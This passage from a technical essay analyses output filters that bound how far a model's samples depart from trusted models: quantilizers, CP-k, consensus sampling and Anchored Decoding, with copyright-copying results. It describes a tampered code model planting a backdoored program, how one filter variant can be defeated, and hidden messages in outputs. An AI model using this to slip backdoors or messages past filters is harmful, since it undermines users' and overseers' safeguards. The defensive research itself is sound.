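Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee on costs has a higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold for every nonnegative cost function, including one that assigns 1 to a single action and 0 to all others, so it is equivalent to a ratio cap on each action. As shown earlier, the best policy under a ratio cap takes outputs from the top of the ranking down. Requiring the guarantee for every cost function makes sense when a developer trusts the base distribution but can't list what might go wrong, though a developer who knows which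 actions are costly can do better by excluding them.

The table compares quantilizers with best-of-n at the same cap. The win rate is the chance of outscoring a fresh reference output. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. The gains are in standard deviations and assume normally distributed scores.

| Ratio cap | Best-of-n win rate | Quantilizer win rate | Best-of-n gain | Quantilizer gain |
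|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 95% | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 2.51 | 2.67 |

Comparing best-of-n and quantilizers at the same KL divergence reverses the result. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats, and a quantilizer with the same KL gains only 1.28 standard deviations. A developer who measures departure only by KL would therefore prefer best-of-10, although the quantilizer caps the probability ratio at about 4 and best-of-10 caps it at 10.

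A system can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the cap on the probability ratio is exactly 1,000/10 = 100. Picking at random from the top ten applies fewer bits of selection than a thousand draws would otherwise allow.

Agents that settle for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction f of the base distribution's actions, is at most 1/f times as likely to do this as the base distribution is. MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends entirely on the choice of base distribution. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The caps multiply across steps, so choosing from the top 10% at each of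 six steps allows a millionfold increase in the probability of a sequence of actions.

### Near access-freeness and the CP-k filter

The rules so far select from the reference's outputs. Vyas and colleagues' CP-k filter instead samples from a more capable model and uses safe models only to check the result.

Near access-freeness is meant to keep a model from copying protected works. It assigns each work a safe model that was not trained on it. A model is k-near access-free if, on every prompt, its divergence from each of these safe models is at most k. The definition allows either KL or max-divergence, and CP-k uses max-divergence.

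Training a separate safe model for every work would take a great deal of compute. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train a model on each half. If each work appears in only one training item, at least one of the two models hasn't seen it. If a work can appear in up to three items, splitting the data into four parts is enough, because three items can fall in at most three of them. The method depends on identifying copies and close variants correctly.

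"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. The definition permits a model to repeat a poem that a user pastes into the prompt and asks for back, because the model that never trained on the poem will repeat it too.

CP-k samples an output y from the capable model, whose probabilities we can call C(y). It accepts y if log[C(y)/Q(y)] ≤ k for every safe model Q, and otherwise resamples. If it accepts a fraction a of samples, then every accepted output satisfies

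P(y) = C(y)/a ≤ e^k Q(y)/a

The max-divergence from each safe model is therefore at most k + log(1/a). The first term comes from the test, and the second comes from resampling. The filter needs 1/a tries on average.

Suppose a customer service assistant has four possible outputs, and there is one safe model:

| Output | Safe model | Capable model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
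| Better answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Request for details | 0.399999 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Card number leak | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 50,000 |

The filter's results depend on the threshold:

| Largest ratio accepted (e^k) | Outputs that pass | Acceptance rate | Guaranteed cap | Actual largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All except the leak | 95% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | Standard answer, request for details | 65% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
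| 1 | Request for details | 5% | 20 | 2.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 makes the guarantee much worse, because nearly all outputs then fail and resampling gives all the probability to the few that pass. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median log ratio of the capable model's outputs, so that half of them pass and resampling only doubles the cap. In their image experiment, k was 500 bits and 96.5% of samples passed, so resampling raised the cap by only 0.05 bits.

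When an output exceeds the threshold, a smooth version of the filter accepts it with probability e^k Q(y)/C(y), using the lowest such value if there are several safe models. With k = 0, this raises the example's acceptance rate from 5% to 65% and lowers the cap from 20 to 1.54. The assistant gives the standard answer 77% of the time, gives the better answer 15% of the time and asks for details 8% of the time. It leaks the card number 1.5 times in a million, whereas the strict filter blocked the leak completely.

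With one safe model, the smooth filter's acceptance rate is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models. That distance is 0.35 here. If the filter abstains after a rejection, the 1/a factor disappears. With k = 0, each output's probability is then the smaller of the two models' probabilities, so no event is more likely than it is under either model, but the filter abstains 35% of the time.

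If two safe models have no outputs in common, CP-k accepts nothing. No other method could do better, since any output would have an infinite ratio relative to at least one of the two models.

### Consensus sampling

CP-k needs someone to specify which models are safe for each work. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir remove this requirement. Suppose there are m models, of which at least s are safe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm works as follows:

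1. Pick one of the m models at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all m.
3. After a rejection, start again. Abstain after R rejections.

For any set E of unsafe outputs, the probability of producing E is at most R times the average probability of E under the s models least likely to produce it.

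To prove this, let A(y) be the average of all m probabilities and B(y) the average of the s smallest. A round samples y with probability A(y) and accepts it with probability B(y)/A(y), so it returns y with probability B(y). Over R rounds, P(y) ≤ R × B(y). Now take any fixed group of s models. B(y) is at most the group's average probability for y, because it averages the s smallest values for that particular output. Adding up over the outputs in E gives

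P(E) ≤ R × (the group's average probability of E)

This holds for every group of s models, and therefore for the s safest.

The proof in the first version of the paper compared the models one rank at a time, which can fail. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of producing an unsafe output, but the unsafe output is different for each model. The larger of the two models' probabilities is 1% for each output, which adds up to 2%, although neither model's risk exceeds 1%. The revised proof compares averages of s models, and the theorem didn't change.

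Suppose three models write code and an attacker has tampered with one so that it always produces a particular program with a hidden backdoor. The other two each produce that program one time in a million. Choosing a model at random would return the backdoor a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling also draws it in a third of rounds, but then accepts it with probability three in a million. Each round therefore returns it with probability one in a million, and ten rounds return it with probability at most ten in a million.

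Kalai, Kalai and Zamir show that the algorithm has the same output distribution as a procedure that draws R outputs from the safe models and lets the unsafe models affect only which draw it returns, or whether it abstains. The unsafe models therefore influence only a choice among R + 1 options, or log₂(R + 1) bits, so they can hide very little information in any one output, even if no inspection could detect a hidden message.

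### How often consensus sampling abstains

Let Z be the probability that a round accepts an output, which is the sum of B(y) over all outputs y. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. To bound Z, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir define the overlap of a group of models by taking the smallest probability that any model in the group assigns to each output and summing over all outputs. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance.

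In the backdoor example, suppose the two safe models have an overlap of 20%. For each output, the second-smallest of the three probabilities is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. B(y) is at least half of that second-smallest probability, so Z is at least 10%. The algorithm therefore abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 1% with 44 rounds.

If more than half the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R, where Δ is the largest overlap among any m − s + 1 of the safe models. The limit on risk still holds without a safe majority, but unsafe models can then force the algorithm to abstain.

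More rounds don't always increase the risk in proportion to R. With Z = 10%, the multiplier after 44 rounds is 9.9, and it can never exceed 1/Z = 10. But the developer may not know Z for a given prompt, and R still limits the risk when Z is tiny. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that, for any given set of models, no other rule can match the algorithm's abstention rate with a lower worst-case multiplier.

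They also suggest a slack parameter L, which multiplies each acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. L has the same role as k in CP-k. It raises the cap to 2^L × R but can greatly reduce abstention.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the frequent abstentions and proposes a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it takes the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. It returns the one for which the m − s largest model probabilities have the highest sum. The bound on risk becomes

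R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that the last step returns something unsafe. The added term is small only if ρ is small or abstention would have been rare.

In the backdoor example with ten rounds, the added term is 0.35ρ, and the tampered model can make ρ large by giving the backdoor a probability of 1, the highest possible sum. If the two safe models agree on the probability of every output they share, the last step returns the backdoor about 94% of the time, so the user receives it in about a third of cases. The paper reports that its version was safer than consensus sampling in experiments, but the example shows that a tampered model can defeat it.

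### Where a multiple of the safe risk is acceptable

Consensus sampling helps only if the safe models' risk is still tolerable when multiplied by R. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), Adam Kalai gave the example of models that attackers can jailbreak perhaps 5% of the time. Allowing a tenfold increase in that rate would make the guarantee nearly worthless. He expects the method to be more useful against hidden messages or deliberately planted vulnerabilities, which an aligned model should be extremely unlikely to produce.

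*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* makes a similar distinction between backdoors and jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor trigger in more than m − s models to get around the filter. But some jailbreaks already work on many models at once, so all the supposedly safe models may fail together.

The paper also notes that its method doesn't show that s of the models are safe, and that leakage can accumulate over repeated use. It adds that some harms, such as unequal treatment of different groups, depend on the pattern across many outputs and don't correspond to any set of unsafe outputs.

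### Output probabilities and overlap

Best-of-n, quantilizers and pass-or-fail filters need only samples from the reference. CP-k and consensus sampling also need the probability that each model gives to an output, including one that another model wrote. This probability is easy to compute for language models but much harder for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps, because many paths lead to the same image. Vyas and colleagues applied their test to the whole path. The cap also holds for the final image, by the data-processing inequality, though the method may need a larger k than a test on the image itself.

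People can't provide such probabilities. As Kalai pointed out in his talk, nobody can look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they would have been to draw exactly that picture. A ratio filter meant to keep a system close to trusted people therefore has to use a model that imitates them, which introduces errors. A selection rule can use the people directly. If ten trusted employees independently draft a reply and an AI system picks one, no event becomes more than ten times as likely as under the employees' average behavior. This requires no probability calculations or imitation model, but the system can do no better than the best draft.

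Ratio filters also need the models to overlap, and the overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose two models differ only in punctuation, and each chooses independently between two styles at each of 1,000 places. One model picks the first style 55% of the time, and the other picks it 45% of the time. Their overlap is 90% for a single choice, 31% for a hundred and about 0.15% for a thousand. With k = 0, a smooth filter would need about 680 tries per output. If the models instead tend to keep the style they started with, as Kalai, Kalai and Zamir expect of good language models, the overlap could stay close to 90%.

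They suggest several ways to increase overlap. One is to use short, constrained answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula. Another is to run the same model with different safety instructions, though all the copies would share any flaw in the model itself. A third is to train large models to stay close to a small, trusted one.

Alternatively, the small model could write the answers while larger models or a proof checker accept only the valid ones. This is the resampling filter again, with its cap of 1/a. If the small model finds a valid proof once in a billion tries, the filter needs a billion samples on average, and the cap is a factor of a billion, which is too high to limit the probability of a one-in-a-million event among the accepted proofs.

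## What was measured when likelihood-ratio filters were run

Copying is a convenient rare event for testing ratio filters because software can detect it and memorization can make it much more likely. A model that was not trained on a novel has almost no chance of writing a page of it word for word, but one that memorized it may do so often.

### Anchored Decoding, token by token

Anchored Decoding, the method of He and colleagues, combines a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a more capable "risky" model trained on ordinary web data. The user sets a budget of k nats per token. For each token, the method does the following:

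1. It gets the next-token probabilities from both models.
2. It calculates an allowance, which is k times the number of tokens up to and including this one, minus the divergence already spent and a deduction for suspicious prompts. A negative result counts as zero.
3. It finds the distribution closest to the risky model whose divergence from the safe model stays within the allowance, samples a token from it, and records the divergence spent.

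In the KL version, the closest distribution is a weighted geometric mean. Each token's probability is proportional to

safe^(1−w) × risky^w

where w is the largest weight between 0 and 1 that fits the allowance. In the max-divergence version, each token's probability is

min(c × risky, e^allowance × safe)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the risky model has memorized the next word of a novel, and the allowance is one nat:

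| Next word | Safe model | Risky model | KL version | Max-divergence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized word | 0.1% | 90% | 22% | 0.27% |
| Ordinary word A | 60% | 7% | 52% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary word B | 39.9% | 3% | 26% | 29.9% |

The KL version raises the memorized word's probability almost exactly to the maximum that one nat of KL allows for a one-in-a-thousand event. This filter therefore produces the worst case whenever the risky model gives a probability near one to a word that is unlikely under the safe model.

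The deduction for suspicious prompts is the average of the five largest positive log ratios among the prompt's tokens. If parts of the prompt are much more probable under the risky model than under the safe model, the risky model may have memorized the source. With a deduction of five nats, the output follows the safe model for the first 50 tokens at k = 0.1, but only for the first five at k = 1.

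### Copying, fluency and facts

He and colleagues prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the real text on six measures of overlap. They scored reductions in copying as a percentage of the gap between the risky model (0%) and the safe model (100%). Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated fluency from 1 to 5. To test factual accuracy, they had the models write short biographies and checked each claim against web search results.

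The researchers tested six pairs of models. The safe model was either Comma 7B or TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained themselves, and the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B or Llama 4 Scout. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 divide text into the same tokens, so for the other pairs the method worked byte by byte.

The table gives results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 with the KL version and outputs of up to 200 tokens. The third column is calculated from the six published overlap scores.

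| k (nats per token) | Total budget (nats) | Copying gap closed | Fluency | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | 100% | 3.02 | 9.4% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 100% | 3.14 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 99.8% | 3.77 | 42.6% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 99.6% | 3.86 | 48.3% |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 4.01 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 4.02 | 53.3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 4.02 | 53.5% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3.5% | 4.05 | 53.7% |
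| Risky model alone | no limit | 0% | 4.04 | 52.0% |

He and colleagues summarize their results as closing up to 75% of the gap while keeping nearly all of the risky model's fluency and accuracy. For this pair, k = 3 does better, closing 94% of the gap with almost no loss on either measure. At k = 1.5, the combined system solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 1.8% for TinyComma.

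Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap, the method beat all the other filters on all six model pairs. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, the next best was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model. It scored 3.77 for fluency, with 44% of claims supported. Instructing Llama not to reproduce copyrighted text reduced the share of continuations that overlapped heavily with the novel only from 27% to 21%.

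The method took only about 1.1 times as long per token as Llama alone, because the safe model is much smaller. The byte-level version took about 1.5 times as long, and its first byte arrived after 3.6 seconds instead of 0.14.

In sample outputs at k = 3, the budget rarely restricted the method, so most tokens were drawn from nearly the risky model's distribution. Copying still fell by 94%, probably because the method intervenes at the few points that matter for copying. The two models disagree most when the risky one is reciting memorized text, and most copied passages begin near the start of the output. If the method changes one early word, the rest of the memorized passage may no longer follow. When prompted with the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the method produced a new scene about ice skating at k = 10, but reproduced the next line and a half of the novel at k = 15.

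The filter can't distinguish a memorized sentence from a memorized fact, since in both cases the risky model assigns high probability to text that the safe model considers improbable. In a sample biography of the South Korean singer IU, the system gave her birthplace as Los Angeles at k = 0.5 and as Seoul at k = 1. As k increased, accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

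### KL against max-divergence

He and colleagues compared the max-divergence and KL versions on TinyComma and Llama 3.1. For a given reduction in copying, the max-divergence version produced more fluent text but more factual errors.

The memorized-word example suggests why. The max-divergence version keeps the risky model's 7-to-3 preference between the two ordinary words, while the KL version moves it toward the safe model's 3-to-2. The max-divergence version's word choice therefore stays closer to that of the risky model, which writes better. But if the word to which the safe model gives a low probability is a person's birthplace, max-divergence limits its probability to 0.27%, while KL lets it reach 22%.

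The max-divergence version probably also saves less of its allowance. If any token in the vocabulary of about 128,000 reaches the clipping limit, the method counts the whole allowance as used, even if it doesn't sample that token. The KL version uses little of its allowance at a step where the models mostly agree.

This comparison can't show which version better limits very rare events. The overlap scores are averages over outputs, and one of them counts the copied words in the first 100 words of each continuation. Copying all 100 words once in 100,000 attempts would add only 0.001 words to that average, while Llama's score is 10.4. The prompts were also chosen to provoke copying that is common without a filter. Two versions could score the same on these prompts and still differ a thousandfold in how often they produce something that neither produced during the test.

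A better test for a known passage needs no sampling. A researcher could feed the passage through each version one token at a time and multiply the probabilities that the filter would give to each correct next token. The product is the exact probability of copying the passage, even if it is one in a trillion.

He and colleagues use KL as their main version because they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for copyright, where courts look for substantial similarity rather than a single suspicious token. But producing a substantially similar text is itself an event, so a multiplicative cap on whole outputs applies to it directly. The better argument for KL is that it preserves more facts.

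### The guarantee at these budgets

Whether the formal guarantee means anything depends on how unlikely the passage is under the safe model. The 350-million-parameter text models of Vyas and colleagues, mentioned earlier, had an average entropy of about 2.24 nats per token. At that rate, the safe model's log-probability for a 200-token passage would be about −448. This is only a rough stand-in for TinyComma on a novel. (The figure assumes that the published entropies are in bits, like the rest of the paper. If they are in nats, as training losses usually are, the log-probability is about −645.)

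| k | Total budget (nats) | Ceiling on copying, max-divergence | Ceiling on copying, total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | e^(−428) | 4.5% |
| 1 | 200 | e^(−248) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 300 | e^(−148) | 67% |
| 3 | 600 | 100% | 100% |

At k = 1, a limit on total KL alone would let the system recite the passage almost half the time. The algorithm is stricter because it limits the sum of the step divergences along every output, not only on average. If a policy's first word committed it to reciting the whole passage, it would reach the limit partway through.

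The strength of the KL limit depends on how the passage's improbability is spread across its tokens. If all 200 tokens are equally unlikely under the safe model, the KL version at k = 1 can copy the passage with a probability of at most about 10⁻³¹. If 40 evenly spaced tokens account for all the improbability and the rest are certain, the limit rises to about 2 × 10⁻¹². Under max-divergence, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ in both cases.

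Shorter quotations get less protection, because the method carries unused budget forward. A 50-token quotation has a log-probability of about −112. At k = 1, if the first 150 tokens of an output use none of the budget, the last 50 can use up to 200 nats, so neither version guarantees anything about the quotation. A fixed limit of one nat per token would keep the quotation's probability below e^(−62) under max-divergence. He and colleagues tried a fixed limit with the KL version, and it gave a worse tradeoff between copying and quality.

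The guarantee is therefore meaningful at k = 1.5, where the measured quality is somewhat below the risky model's. At k = 3 and k = 5 the guarantee is vacuous, or nearly so if 645 nats is the right figure, so the large reductions in copying were observed but not guaranteed. The byte-level runs used the same values of k for each byte, with up to 800 bytes per output, so their total budgets were four times as large. With Comma 7B and Llama at k = 3 per byte, one sample output reproduced several sentences of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

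All these figures also depend on the safe model not having been trained on the passage. He et al. warn that famous lines can appear in openly licensed blog posts and forums.

### CP-k on images and overlap on text

Vyas and colleagues tested the CP-k filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images and a separate test set. They added many copies of two test images to the training data to stand in for copyrighted works. These copies made up about 2% of the training data. The researchers trained one model on all the data and two others on half each, with only one of the two images in each half.

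The model trained on everything often reproduced both images. When Vyas and colleagues calculated the log ratio for each of its outputs, the results fell into a high group containing only copies and a low group containing only ordinary pictures. The 500-bit (347-nat) threshold fell between the groups, so the 3.5% of outputs it rejected were the copies. None of the 2,000 filtered images was a copy, while about 70 would have been expected without the filter. Finding no copies in a sample of that size shows only that the copying rate after filtering is below about 0.15%.

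A CIFAR-10 image has a typical log-probability of about −5,320 under a good image model. By that estimate, even with the full 347-nat increase, the filtered model's chance of reproducing a protected image exactly is below e^(−4,900).

The estimate covers only exact copies, as Vyas and colleagues point out, and an image has many near-copies. Each image here consists of 3,072 brightness values, and about e^4,944 images match a given one to within two brightness levels at every value. If each were as likely as the original, which is surely too pessimistic, the bound on the probability of producing any of them would be about e^(−32). If three levels were allowed, the bound would exceed 1 and rule nothing out. The clear gap between the two groups of log ratios is better evidence that the filter works than the size of the budget.

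The text experiment by Vyas and colleagues also shows how much models trained on separate data overlap. They merged pairs of such models by taking, for each token, either the smaller of the two probabilities or their geometric mean, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

| Model size | Typical overlap | Max-divergence per token (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 70% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
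| 350 million parameters | 85% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The overlap was greater between the larger models, and the merged models predicted text slightly better than the originals did. This suggests that merging can lose little quality when both models have learned the same things from different examples. But the overlap is an average over ordinary text, and it could be close to zero on a passage that only one model has memorized. Vyas and colleagues did not measure copying in this experiment.

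### Does near access-freeness prevent copying?

Aloni Cohen argues in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness, the standard behind both filters, is not enough to prevent infringement. One of his proofs uses the attack described earlier, in which a user recovers a text a few bits at a time over many prompts. Other researchers have shown in experiments that repeated querying weakens such protection.

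Another proof uses only one prompt. Suppose the training procedure gives each model a lookup table from short descriptions to works in its training data. A user describes a particular children's book without quoting it, and only the first of two models was trained on that book. The first model returns the book with probability 1, while the second returns it with some tiny positive probability.

Merging the models by taking the smaller probability for each output leaves every output except the book at zero. Rescaling then raises the book's probability from nearly zero to 1. This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their cap depends on how much the models overlap on each prompt, and for this prompt the cap is loose enough to allow a probability of 1.

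Under the same construction, CP-k, which has a fixed threshold, sometimes resamples forever. Anchored Decoding also has a fixed budget, but it can always return the safe model's distribution, so a lack of overlap doesn't loosen its cap. It would still recite the book if the total budget were large enough, and the budget resets with each new prompt.

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann also raise a legal objection. They argue that someone who copied a work from its owner can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Cohen agrees, and thinks the comparison with a model that lacked access has no legal force of its own. In his view, any protection the standard gives comes from making similar outputs unlikely.

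Cohen concedes that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings, and that it protects a user who sends a single prompt unrelated to the training data. Vyas et al. had already said that their method can't rule out infringement in every setting and that courts might not adopt their test. He et al. likewise say that their guarantee is not a legal certification.

As a replacement, Cohen proposes a standard that covers a user's whole interaction with the model. It protects anyone who would have been very unlikely to copy a work if the model had never trained on it. He proves that differentially private training meets this standard if at most one training item derives from each protected work. Let β be the user's chance of copying in that hypothetical case, and N the number of protected works represented in the training data. With pure differential privacy, the user's real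 chance of copying any protected work is at most

(e^ε N + 1)β

This is the same multiplicative cap, applied to everything the user does with the model and added up over all the works. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of at most about three in a billion. The paper gives about one in a million, which doesn't follow from its formula. Cohen thinks careful users could reach a β of one in a million or perhaps one in a billion. He also thinks developers could build a suitable dataset with tens of thousands of items, which might be enough for fine-tuning. But he calls it hopeless to build one large enough to train a foundation model from scratch.
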